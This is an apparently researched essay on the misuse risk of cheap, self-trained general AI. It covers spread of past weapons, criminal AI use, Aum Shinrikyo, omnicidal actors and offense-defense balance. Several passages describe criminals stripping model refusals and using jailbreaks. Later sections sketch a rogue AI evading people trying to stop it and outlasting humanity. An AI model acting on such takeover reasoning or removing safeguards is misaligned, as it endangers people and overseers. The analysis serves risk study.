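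According to Cronin, weapons spread most easily if they are cheap, simple, portable, useful for many purposes and good as symbols. Deborah Avant, one of the reviewers, objects that almost all of these features also make a technology useful for peaceful purposes, so controls can easily do more harm than good. Because Cronin chose dynamite and the AK-47 for their unusually large effect on political violence, these cases help explain how a dangerous technology spreads, but not how often one does.

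Neither theory explains EternalBlue well. It cost users nothing and required little change in how criminals already worked, which fits Horowitz's account of technologies that spread fast, but it came from one of the most closed institutions in the world. A closed origin seems to limit the spread of software only until the first leak.

### Which bottlenecks would remain for cheap general AI?

The table compares the four things that held small groups back. The last row is based on the cheapest case discussed earlier, in which someone has published working code and ten gaming cards are enough to train a general AI.

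| Technology | Material | Skill | Money | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | The strongest barrier | Slows even states by years | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Few groups |
| Strong encryption | None | Low once companies built it into apps | Almost none | Nearly everyone |
| Reconstructed virus | Some, through DNA suppliers | High | About $100,000 | Very few groups |
| EternalBlue | None | Low after the leak | Almost none | Many criminals, some states |
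| Small armed drone | Explosives | Moderate | Hundreds or thousands of dollars | Groups already fighting |
| General AI on ten gaming cards | Chips that are on general sale | Some to train it, less to use it | About $5,000 | Nearly everyone, for ordinary uses |

The need for materials would hardly limit small developers in this case. A government that tried to restrict gaming cards would face the same opposition from industry and customers that protected dynamite. If training took a large data-center cluster, chips would be a stronger barrier, but still a weaker one than plutonium, because their owners use them for many harmless things.

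A developer would still need some skill to get the training to work, but a working AI can supply much of the skill its owner lacks. Building the skill for one laboratory method into a PCR machine took years, while a general AI would do something similar for thousands of skills. Tacit knowledge has always spread slowly because each person has to learn it again. If one copy of an AI learned a skill by practice, its developer could copy the skill along with the software.

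An AI's advice wouldn't immediately give a person practical skill. This matters most in biology and chemistry, where a lack of such skill helped hold back Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. An AI that could watch through a camera and correct mistakes would teach better than a manual, though probably not as well as a year in an expert's laboratory. Nobody can measure how much it would improve on a manual until such a system exists.

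The AI couldn't remove the material barriers to other weapons either. A group using it to build a nuclear weapon would still need plutonium and would still have to get past guards and inspectors. Hacking requires only computers and an internet connection, and the strongest language models can already find serious flaws in software. Cheap general AI would therefore probably cause trouble first in computer networks, where EternalBlue is the closest precedent, and last where an attack needs a rare material.

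Money would matter less than it did for most weapons, and the organizational capacity Horowitz describes might too. The Islamic State needed buyers, workshops, pilots and record-keeping to run its drones. Copies of an AI could do much of that work for one person, who would have no colleagues to persuade and none who might inform the police. Cronin expected non-state groups to use partly autonomous systems but thought they were unlikely to get full artificial intelligence, a forecast that cheap training would overturn.

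Motive is the one restraint that cheap, capable AI wouldn't directly weaken. Most people who could train a general AI would want help with their work or a way to make money, and very few would want to kill strangers.

### Where the comparison breaks down

These precedents were all narrow. Microsoft closed the flaw that EternalBlue used with a single fix, and nobody could turn the tool into a different one without finding a new flaw. A general AI could look for the next flaw itself, switch to fraud or help design a weapon. Defenders could no longer wait for one threat to appear and then fix it, although they could use general AI too.

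The record is also biased toward disasters that people survived, because if a small group had used an earlier technology to kill everyone, nobody would be left to report it. The limited harm that small groups have caused so far is therefore weaker evidence about extreme risks than about ordinary ones.

None of the five technologies acts on its own. A plutonium core does nothing until somebody detonates it, and a quadcopter lands when its battery runs low. WannaCry and NotPetya came closest, because they spread without further instructions, and NotPetya spread well beyond Ukraine, even to the Russian oil company Rosneft. But both programs only followed steps their programmers had written, so WannaCry could not find another way to continue after Hutchins registered the address. A general AI pursuing a goal of its own could look for a way around people trying to stop it.

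A lack of harmful intent is a weaker safeguard with AI, because even a hobbyist who only wanted help with a business could lose control of a system that then did great harm.

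## Who would misuse a general AI they had trained themselves?

The small minority who would deliberately misuse a general AI includes criminals after money, terrorists with political aims, and omnicidal actors, who want to kill everyone or nearly everyone.

| | Criminals after money | Terrorists with political aims | Omnicidal actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they want | Income, without getting caught | A different government, border or society | Nobody left alive, or only a chosen few |
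| How many | Probably millions, counting petty fraudsters | Tens of thousands in the largest groups at their height | Unknown, with few on record |
| Resources | From almost nothing up to gangs with paid staff | From one person up to groups that hold territory | Usually one person with little money |
| What restrains them | Prison, and the need for victims who can pay | Retaliation, and the need for supporters | Lack of skill and of willing helpers |

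If training cost $5,000, almost anyone in the table who had the skill could pay. If it cost $500,000, a successful ransomware gang could still afford it. These gangs, which lock or steal files and demand money, took about $800 million from their victims in 2024, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. A lone person who wanted everyone dead probably couldn't afford $500,000, and would have to wait for training to get cheaper or for somebody else to share a finished system.

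### What criminals do with AI now

Europol, the European Union's police agency, warned in March 2025 that AI was helping criminal networks automate and expand their operations. That August, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them included suspected state hackers, makers of commercial spyware and fraudsters with a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic is concerned that attackers can use AI at every stage of a break-in, and so attack more targets faster with fewer people. It is less concerned about AI writing code to exploit software flaws, which it thinks commentators worry about too much.

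Security companies have seen the same change. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) describes the firm Acronis's investigation of a single operator who had connected more than ten AI models to hacking tools and gave them orders through chat apps. The operation involved government systems in Taiwan, universities in Thailand and telephone data in Mexico. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* says that in November 2026 Google reported finding a server where AI models, without a person stepping in, studied software updates to work out which flaws had been fixed, then wrote and ran code to exploit them.

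Most attacks that use AI still need a person to pick the target and make the main decisions. Red Security, a Russian security company, analyzed more than 700,000 posts on criminal forums from October 2025 to October 2026. Offers of complete AI services tripled, reaching 34% of the posts about AI attacks and fraud, but only 12% of these services automated a large part of an attack. One of the few fully automated tools was JadePuffer, an extortion program that went on sale in July. In its first known attack, a language model explored the victim's network, stole passwords and encrypted the data by itself.

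These companies sell security or AI and tend to publish their most striking cases, so their reports can't show how common such attacks are. Sellers on criminal forums are even less reliable. One claimed his AI hacking tool had found 1,072 weaknesses on 199 computers, but nobody could check this.

### Do any criminals train their own models?

No public report seems to describe a gang that trained a language model from scratch. Criminals use models that others have trained. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyzes prompts that Cisco Talos collected from attackers' own machines, which ran commercial tools such as Claude Code and Gemini. Red Security found that the "dark" chatbots on criminal forums were either public models without their safety filters or platforms set up for crime. WormGPT, the best known, reportedly began in 2023 as a version of GPT-J, an open model from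 EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who tried to copy GPT-3.

Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) summarizes a study of 16 criminal forums by the firm Bitsight. One seller's hacking tool ran on stolen access to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, so the theft victims paid for the attacks. More skilled criminals were turning to open-weight models, which they could run on rented servers. They ranked these models by how readily they complied with requests, and some criminals removed the models' refusals themselves. A reseller charged about 5 cents per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for the open model GLM, while its developer charged $1.12.

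State-backed hackers also benefit from the most advanced models without owning them, according to Feike Hacquebord, a researcher at the security company TrendAI. LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies* quotes him as saying, "What matters is access".

DeepNude, an app that turned photos of clothed women into fake nudes, is a partial exception. An anonymous programmer built it in 2019 by training a small image model that followed a published design. He withdrew it within days of the first press reports, but people still use copies. Training was cheap, and no respectable company would have sold such a product.

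Criminals would likewise have little reason to spend even $5,000 on training a general AI if they could download an equally good one for free. They would have much more reason if the only general AIs belonged to companies that guarded them well. A gang that trained its own could then sell copies on the existing forums, so many more criminals could be using general AI than were able to train it.

### How much compute does misuse need?

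Many crimes don't need general AI. In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Prateek Puri of the research organization RAND estimated what criminals could do with models of fewer than 30 billion parameters, which run on ordinary consumer hardware. Puri started by averaging the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six benchmark tests. The model size needed to average 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year.

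He then estimated the compute that several kinds of harmful campaign would take:

1. He chose real cases as a guide to scale, including the automated posting around the Brexit referendum and an email scam that cost a company millions of dollars.
2. He broke each campaign into the text, images and audio that somebody would have to generate.
3. He measured the compute for each item on a V100, an older Nvidia data-center card.
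4. He repeated the calculation many times with different assumptions about model size, message length and image quality.

Ten V100s, which Puri says cost thousands of dollars secondhand, would provide more computing power than any campaign requires, even by his high estimates. He also measured ordinary uses such as predicting protein structures and training a recommendation system, and each took more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. A legal limit low enough to stop the scams would therefore also stop a lot of legitimate research and business.

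Puri shows through simulation that generating the material takes little compute, but not that the campaigns would work. He cites studies in which people spotted fake faces and voices only about 60% of the time, and one in which a model with 7 billion parameters was more persuasive than a human comparison group. He also concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small can carry out the campaigns, and that developers may have tuned models to do well on the benchmarks. A scammer also needs accounts, phone numbers and a way to move the money, none of which takes much compute.

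The study covers only people running models that someone else had trained. Cheap general AI would make less difference to bulk scams, which small models can apparently handle already, than to crimes that take weeks of skilled, adaptable work.

### What self-training removes

A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse harmful requests, log what people ask, close accounts and take the model offline. In the cases it describes, Anthropic stopped the activity, used what it learned to improve its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared information with the authorities. Criminals get around these controls with stolen accounts and with jailbreaks, which are tricks for making a model ignore its safety rules. But the records can still be useful later. After a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025, killing himself and injuring four others,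 investigators found records of him asking an AI chat program about explosives.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals and already escapes the other controls. Training a model from scratch also avoids the precautions a developer would take before release, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

An individual criminal therefore removes more obstacles by switching from a company's model to an open-weight one than by going on to train their own. In either case, the police could still trace the money, the equipment and the attacks. Google's researchers noted that automated hacking tools can produce recognizable network traffic and leave evidence behind.

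### Helpers who can't inform on their boss

Criminal enterprises use a lot of labor, and copies of an AI could replace much of it. The United Nations human rights office estimated in 2023 that gangs were holding at least 220,000 people in Myanmar and Cambodia and forcing them to run online scams. The gangs have to house and guard these people, and some escape and tell others what happened.

When terrorists recruit more people, the main drawback is the risk that one of them will lose heart or inform the police. In the early 1970s two students in Chicago founded RISE, a group that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened people. Some of their recruits went to the authorities, and the police arrested the founders before they had hurt anyone.

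*Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes the need to recruit others as a major restraint on anyone who wants to destroy humanity. It considers it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want to. But doing it is much harder for one person than for a group, and the members of a group usually have to share the motive. Far fewer belief systems could unite a group behind such a plan than could lead one disturbed person to it. An AI that could do the other members' work would remove the need to recruit them.

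Most terrorists wouldn't want a general AI's help to kill everyone. Torres (2016) points out in *Who would destroy the world?* that the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by destroying global society, and that the Islamic State needs a world to rule. Groups like these would more likely use general AI for propaganda, fundraising, hacking or flying drones. They could do great damage, but their goals would give them a reason to stop long before killing everyone.

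The AI would reliably help its owner only if the owner had achieved intent alignment, the narrower aim of making an AI try to do what its operator wants, whether or not that is good for others. A fraudster whose AI ignored instructions might lose money or get caught, so criminals have some interest in intent alignment. People who want everyone dead have less reason to fear losing control of their AI. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that a terrorist could disregard alignment research and build a superintelligence with no safeguards.

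### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo came closer than any other wealthy group to attempting mass killing with weapons it made itself. Shoko Asahara founded the sect in Japan in the 1980s and taught that a third world war was coming, which only the spiritually advanced and those under Aum's protection would survive. After all of its candidates lost in the 1990 parliamentary election, Aum tried to start that war. It had thousands of followers, including trained scientists, and estimates of its assets range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about a billion.

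The biological program came first. In 1990 the sect released what it believed was botulinum toxin, a nerve poison, near the Imperial Palace, the parliament and American military bases. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* explains that crude production had left the toxin harmless, and nobody noticed the attacks. In 1993 the sect released anthrax over a Tokyo neighborhood. Residents complained about a smell, and some birds and pets died, but no people fell ill.

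Aum had more success with chemical weapons. It killed eight people with the nerve gas sarin in Matsumoto in 1994, then thirteen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and injured thousands. But its chemical plant never reached its planned output, and for the subway attack it hurriedly made an impure batch because it expected a police raid.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed members of Aum Shinrikyo, some of them on death row, for a report published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he explained why the sect did better with chemical weapons than with biological ones. A trained chemist can follow a recipe, he said, but "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had trained as a virologist. Rosenau's *Aum Shinrikyo's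 Biological Weapons Program* (2001) concluded that biological weapons may be far harder for terrorists to make than many people had claimed.

Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, found that the sect kept going after repeated setbacks, which suggests that a determined group with better advice might eventually have succeeded. Shortly before the subway attack, members left briefcases in a Tokyo station that were supposed to release botulinum toxin, but the man assigned to fill them reportedly had misgivings and put in something harmless. An AI the sect had trained itself would have had such misgivings only if its training had given it some.

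Some of Aum's history counts against the idea that large conspiracies give themselves away. The sect worked on weapons for about five years, and the police raided its buildings only after the subway attack. Asahara's authority, and the sect's willingness to kill people who left or opposed it, seem to have kept most members quiet.

### Can AI supply the missing skill?

Aum's scientists lacked practical experience, and a recent experiment tested whether a chatbot can make up for that. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on tasks that model how a biologist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that is common in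 gene therapy and isn't known to cause disease.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the ordinary internet. In the AI group, 4 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the internet group.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the true success rate, a trial of this size would still have failed to detect it more often than not. Other results were somewhat better for AI:

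- In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. This narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.
- More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
- When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have helped considerably or not at all.

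Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, and people in the AI group found them less helpful as the weeks went by.

The trial probably understates what a determined attacker could gain from AI, because a real attacker could work for longer, recruit someone with experience and use newer models. It also overstates the danger in one way, because the researchers supplied a safe, well-stocked laboratory that most attackers would have to build or break into.

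AI developers are more worried than this result alone would justify. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, people using its model Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as a comparison group on written plans for acquiring a biological weapon, but a chatbot should help more with planning than with the rest of the job. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

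This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' findings, because an expert team might benefit from advice that a beginner can't carry out. No public laboratory trial seems to have tested beginners with 2026 models. A general AI that could operate laboratory equipment itself would also go well beyond the chatbots in the trial.

### How many people want everyone dead?

Nobody has a reliable count of people who want to kill everyone. In *Agential Risks* (2016), Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, writes that anyone aiming at complete extinction must be willing to die and must also want everyone else to die. Torres found no notable group that had combined the two. Heaven's Gate, an American sect, killed only its own members in 1997, and Aum expected its followers to survive.

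Torres then gives examples of individuals who might have pressed a "doomsday button", including the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 and James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's offices in 2010 because he wanted people to stop having children. These are guesses, since none of them had that power. Others wanted something less than extinction, such as Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber known as the Unabomber, who hoped to end industrial civilization. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, therefore separates four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, triggering an apocalyptic war and causing extinction.

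Torres has also compiled a list of people who expressed a wish to kill everyone. Simon Knutsson, a philosopher, objected that it leaves out anyone who holds such views but keeps quiet. The list probably also includes some people who would never have acted. The Palm Springs bomber shows that the motive can be real. He attacked a fertility clinic and called himself a pro-mortalist, meaning roughly that he thought it better to die than to go on suffering.

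In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos counted people with relevant skills and found about 180,000 who had written five or more relevant papers in PubMed, a database of medical research. His model multiplies the number of people able to end civilization by the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. He had data for the first number but had to assume the second.

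The result depends largely on the assumed yearly chance per person. If each of the 180,000 had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilization, civilization would have an even chance of lasting about four years. At one in a billion, that becomes nearly 4,000 years. Past experience rules out very little. Even if all 180,000 had been able to end civilization for the last ten years, its survival would show only that the yearly chance per person was probably below about two in a million. People who write biology papers may also be much less likely to want to end civilization than people in general.

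Torres's example of 500 people with a doomsday button is a thought experiment about accidents, not an estimate. If each of them had a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by mistake, someone would almost certainly press it within ten years.

If one person in a billion wants to kill everyone, there are about eight such people in the world, and if one in a million does, there are about 8,000. We have no data that would distinguish between these rates. The people who trained a general AI would also not be a random sample of the population. Someone who wanted to kill everyone would have an unusually strong reason to learn how to train one, although severe depression or psychosis might make it hard to finish a long technical project.

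Kallenborn and Ackerman judged the likelihood of terrorists causing human extinction "extremely low", at least in the near to medium term, because the few who wanted it lacked the means. They also wrote that terrorists would be more likely to get hold of a superintelligence if building one took only a laptop and a connection to the cloud. Byrnes expects the requirements to be close to that.

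## Could defenders with general AI protect everyone else?

Defenders have to stop every attempt to kill everyone, while an attacker needs only one success. But the defenders would have general AI too, and the largest companies and governments would have far more of it than any small actor. Whether that is enough depends largely on the offense-defense balance, meaning the resources needed to attack successfully compared with those needed to prevent the attack.

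*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) treats the balance as the ratio of what an attacker must spend to win to what the defender has spent. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, defense has a three-to-one advantage. The ratio differs from one kind of attack to another, and it can change as both sides spend more, so beating a defender who has spent $2 million might take much more or much less than $6 million. This effect of scale is important because general AI would let both sides do far more at the same time.

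### Why more effort can help attackers first

Their main example is the search for software flaws. An attacker wants flaws that the defender hasn't found, because the defender will fix the rest. If a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, then on average

flaws only the attacker knows = A × (N − D) / N

The fraction is the chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw. The table works this out for a system with 100 flaws.

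| Flaws the defender finds | Left to an attacker who finds as many | Left to an attacker who finds a tenth as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 21 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 70 | 21 | 2.1 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides have found few of the flaws, they mostly find different ones, so extra effort by both gives the attacker more ways in. Once the defender has found more than half, extra effort by both leaves the attacker with fewer. A defender who is ten times as productive does much better throughout. But an attacker may need only one flaw, and the last column stays near or above one until the defender has found almost all of them.

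The model assumes that the two sides search independently, that nobody adds new flaws, and that each hour of work finds as many flaws as the last. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that if both sides used similar automated tools, they would tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. New flaws would help the attacker. Programmers now use AI to write a lot of code, and if that code introduces flaws faster than defenders remove them, defenders never get past the middle of the table. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) discusses the model in a study of organizations that lag behind in security. The model fits these organizations worst, because it counts a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it, and they can take months or years to install a fix.

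The same pattern should appear in other kinds of conflict if the defender can stop an attack at any point by guarding that point fully, and has enough resources to guard every point. A wall along half a border is much less than half as useful as a complete one. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defense against swarms of drones may meet these conditions, but missile defense probably doesn't.

### When publishing helps defenders

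A developer who finds a cheap way to train general AI would have to decide whether to publish it. Security researchers usually publish the software flaws they find, after giving the company time to prepare a fix. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when this practice suits other fields in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Publication does little harm if attackers would soon have learned the same thing anyway, or couldn't use it. It does a lot of good if it prompts more people to work on a defense, and if a good defense exists and can reach everyone cheaply.

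Software flaws score well on most of these points. By contrast, in 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and its lock. Fixing the flaw would have meant replacing locks by hand all over the world, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Designs for uranium centrifuges are worse still, because they help people build bombs but don't help anyone build better shelters.

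Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They expect the people who gain most to be in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. Small actors fit that description almost exactly in the case of a cheap training algorithm. The largest companies have a good chance of finding the algorithm on their own, so publishing it would help small actors much more. Publishing would also let thousands of outside researchers study how to make the resulting systems safe, a benefit that Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only briefly.

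### Four kinds of attack

A defender with a large data center could run thousands or millions of copies of a general AI. These copies would speed up every step that consists of thinking, such as finding a flaw or designing a vaccine, but would help less with steps that depend on factories, regulators or the public. The table gives recent examples of how long steps of the second kind take.

| Kind of attack | Recent case | How long the defense took |
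|---|---|---|
| Computer | Log4Shell, a flaw in a free component of very many programs (2021) | A fix within days, but a US government review expected vulnerable copies to remain for a decade or longer |
| Biological | Covid-19, a natural outbreak | One vaccine design in about two days, the first authorization after 11 months, and a first dose for about 58% of the world after two years |
| Persuasion | Fraud with cloned voices and faces | First widely reported in 2019, and still good enough in 2024 to cost the engineering firm Arup about $25 million |
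| Physical | Small drones over airports | Sightings closed London's Gatwick airport in 2018, and Copenhagen's and Munich's in 2025 |

Extra copies of a general AI would help defenders most against computer attacks, because defenders and attackers would do nearly the same work. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* argues that AI tools for finding flaws help defenders more than attackers, because fixing a flaw denies it to attackers for good. It also predicts that people will have AI write small, single-use programs that outsiders would rarely get to examine. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists other advantages for defenders, including their greater numbers and the time attacks take. But attackers choose whom to strike and when, while defenders have more bureaucracy and need to keep their systems working.

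A website's owner can fix a security flaw for all its users at once, and phones and browsers mostly update themselves within weeks, but hospital scanners and factory controllers may never get an update. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* says attackers have had the advantage across the internet for decades, and recommends defenses that protect many organizations at once. A general AI would be very useful to a company that runs millions of customers' computers, but much less useful to a hospital that can't switch off its old machines.

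In biology, defenders already design some vaccines in days, so faster design would save little of the time in the table. The rest of that time went on trials, manufacturing and distribution. An AI might shorten the trials by predicting side effects, but regulators would need good reasons to trust its predictions. Chris Said, commenting on a forum essay about the offense-defense balance, adds that attackers who could easily make new viruses might release hundreds. Nobody would want hundreds of vaccinations, and some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine.

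Defenses that work against any airborne germ, such as good masks and cleaner indoor air, look more promising, as do checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Countries could put these in place before an attack, but fitting air filters in most public buildings would take years, and a very contagious germ could spread worldwide in weeks. Biology therefore gives attackers the largest speed advantage of the four, although it demands hands-on skill that beginners mostly lacked in the trial described earlier.

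Running more copies of a defensive AI may not help much against persuasion, because the person under attack has limited attention. A defender's AI could warn people about a suspicious call, but the attacker's could explain the warning away. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that recognizing people by voice is useful, so nobody can simply remove the weakness that fake voices exploit. Software that detected fake voices might have to listen to everyone's calls and would sometimes flag real ones. Research on Grover, an early AI that wrote fake news articles, also found that after Grover's detector had filtered its articles, those that got through were harder to detect.

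Procedures work better than trying to detect fake messages. In an afternoon, a company can make a rule that employees must call back on a known number before sending money. Persuading billions of people to adopt similar habits takes many years, and they might then distrust true messages too.

AI copies could watch every camera around a power station and aim guns at attacking drones, but somebody would still have to build and install the guns, jammers or nets. Attackers can also choose where to strike. In June 2025 Ukraine used 117 drones hidden in trucks to attack bombers at several Russian air bases, including one in Siberia that Russia had not expected to have to defend against such an attack.

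Defenders respond once they see the danger. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* gives the example of $10,000 worth of drones that can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The navy won't keep losing carriers, because any protection that costs less than a carrier is worth buying. Owners of more valuable targets can spend more to protect them. This reasoning works less well for thousands of schools and markets that no one can afford to guard, or for an attack so large that nobody is left to adjust afterwards.

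### The head start

During the critical period, when only the leading developers have a capability, defenders can use it to fix weaknesses before most attackers get it. AISI's tests suggest that this period lasts about four to seven months for hacking.

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to use this gap. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic decided not to release it to the public. Under a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about a dozen large organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. In a single release of its Firefox browser, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that the model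 had found.

AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is little evidence of how the model would perform against well-guarded networks, but many real networks are not well guarded.

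The restricted release showed that early access can get a lot of flaws fixed, and also how hard it is to fix them in time:

- When Anthropic announced the program, developers had not yet fixed more than 99% of the flaws the model had found. People had to check each report, and volunteers maintain much of the affected software.
- About two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards. It did almost as well as Mythos Preview in AISI's tests.
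- Bloomberg reported that a few unauthorized people had gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor.
- Each published fix tells attackers where the flaw was. As Google found, criminals already use AI to study updates and attack anyone who hasn't installed them.

How much a head start helps defenders depends on how fast fixes spread. Suppose attackers get the capability five months after defenders do. If half of the remaining vulnerable computers install the fix each month, about 3% are still vulnerable by then. If half install it every six months, about 56% are still vulnerable. These rates are invented, but browsers are closer to the first and industrial equipment to the second.

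A cheap training algorithm could make the defenders' head start much shorter. If its discoverer published working code, defenders and attackers would get it on the same day. Keeping it secret would leave more time, but only for the discoverer. Byrnes argues that there is no time to prepare once word gets out, but that until then most of the people who would need to prepare won't know about the danger. If his critics are right and large companies get general AI first, those companies could spend months or years on defense before small actors caught up.

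### Does the balance ever change much?

History might suggest that cheap general AI won't change the balance between attackers and defenders very much. Tabarrok (2023) notes in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that the share of the world's people who died in war each year showed almost no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013, even though armies went from swords to airstrikes. Since the 1970s the cost of computing has fallen by a factor of about ten million, and criminals still haven't taken over the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen by a factor of about a million, with no visible rise in biological attacks. Tabarrok suggests that attackers also have to defend. A country that invades has to hold what it conquers, and a hacker needs good security, so a technology that favors attack or defense may leave the balance of power where it was.

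However, war deaths are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defense. A strong defense can make a war longer and deadlier, as machine guns and trenches did in the First World War. The balance has also shifted before. Ben Stewart, replying to Tabarrok, points to castles, which favored defenders until cannons could knock them down. Computing has had at least one large shift too. According to Aspen Digital, the policy program of the Aspen Institute, the owner of an early computer could protect it by locking the door and checking who came in, but networks exposed every flaw to attackers anywhere. Since then, the balance may have been stable while still favoring attackers.

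The better lesson from history may be humility, since attempts to forecast changes in the balance between attack and defense have often failed, according to War on the Rocks. That record counts equally against confident predictions that AI will favor attackers or defenders.

Tabarrok's explanation also doesn't fit the people who worry researchers most. Wei Dai, another commenter, observes that someone who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon is not also a defender. The writer Gwern adds that states could have built nuclear weapons designed to poison whole continents with radiation, but had no use for them because they meant to go on living on the same planet. The absence of such attacks in the past therefore can't show that one is impossible.

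An AI acting against its developer's wishes might have even less reason to hold back. Unlike an army, it doesn't need food, water or air, so if it poisoned the atmosphere, its computers could keep running while people had to spend enormous sums on sealed shelters. It would also need an advantage only once, for long enough to win.

The weak point in this argument is that the AI needs power and chips, so killing the people who supply them would also end the AI. Byrnes thinks an AI could wipe out humanity and rebuild industry with very little preparation, partly because he expects there to be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. If replacing human workers would instead take many years, past wars are a somewhat better guide during those years, but they would still be no guide to an AI that had a reckless or confused goal or that a person had ordered to destroy everyone.

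### Would the big AIs contain the small ones?

Many people expect the strongest AIs to keep the weaker ones in check. A commenter on *The bullseye framework my case against AI doom* argues that a rogue person or AI's chance of taking over the world depends mostly on how capable it is relative to everyone else. On that view, the main thing to avoid is one actor getting far ahead, and small developers would be fairly harmless even with general AI, because a giant company with a thousand times their computing power would have stronger systems and many more copies of them.

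Byrnes objects that absolute capability matters too. An AI that can design a pandemic germ doesn't have to defeat a bigger AI to release it. To protect people, the bigger AI has to prepare in advance or find the attacker in time, and its owner may never have asked it to do either. Large actors with aligned AI might fail to coordinate, or might not try to guard the world against a careless group with a few graphics cards.

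The incentives partly support his view. Suppose that guarding everyone would cost $10 billion a year and prevent $100 billion in losses, spread evenly over 100 large companies. Together they would gain $90 billion, but each would save only $1 billion, so none would pay for it alone. Governments exist partly to solve such problems. But if an attack could cross any border, governments would face the same problem among themselves, and one country that tolerated careless developers could undo the others' efforts.

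On the other hand, a large developer will sometimes pay to protect others. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million worth of use of the model. But fixing software is the easy case for cooperation, because the partners wanted the flaws in their own products fixed and nobody had to give anything up or stop a third party from doing anything.

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Barten and Martin, 2025) sets out the legal problems with stopping a third party. An AI that obeys its owner has to stay within the law, because the owner is liable for what it does. A company's AI could defend its customers' computers, but couldn't legally break into a stranger's to switch off a dangerous system. A police AI could act only after someone had broken the law, and only in its own country. An army's AI could act abroad, at the risk of starting a war. A hostile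 AI could ignore the law, breaking into servers and hiring people with stolen money. But the defenders would have some advantages, including public trust, legal access to money and help from the authorities.

They also point out a weakness in the usual advice to rely on several imperfect layers of defense, so that one may catch what another misses. Layers help when an attacker has to get through all of them. If an attacker needs to succeed in only one domain, for instance with a germ against which there is no defense, strong protection for computers and airports won't stop the attack.

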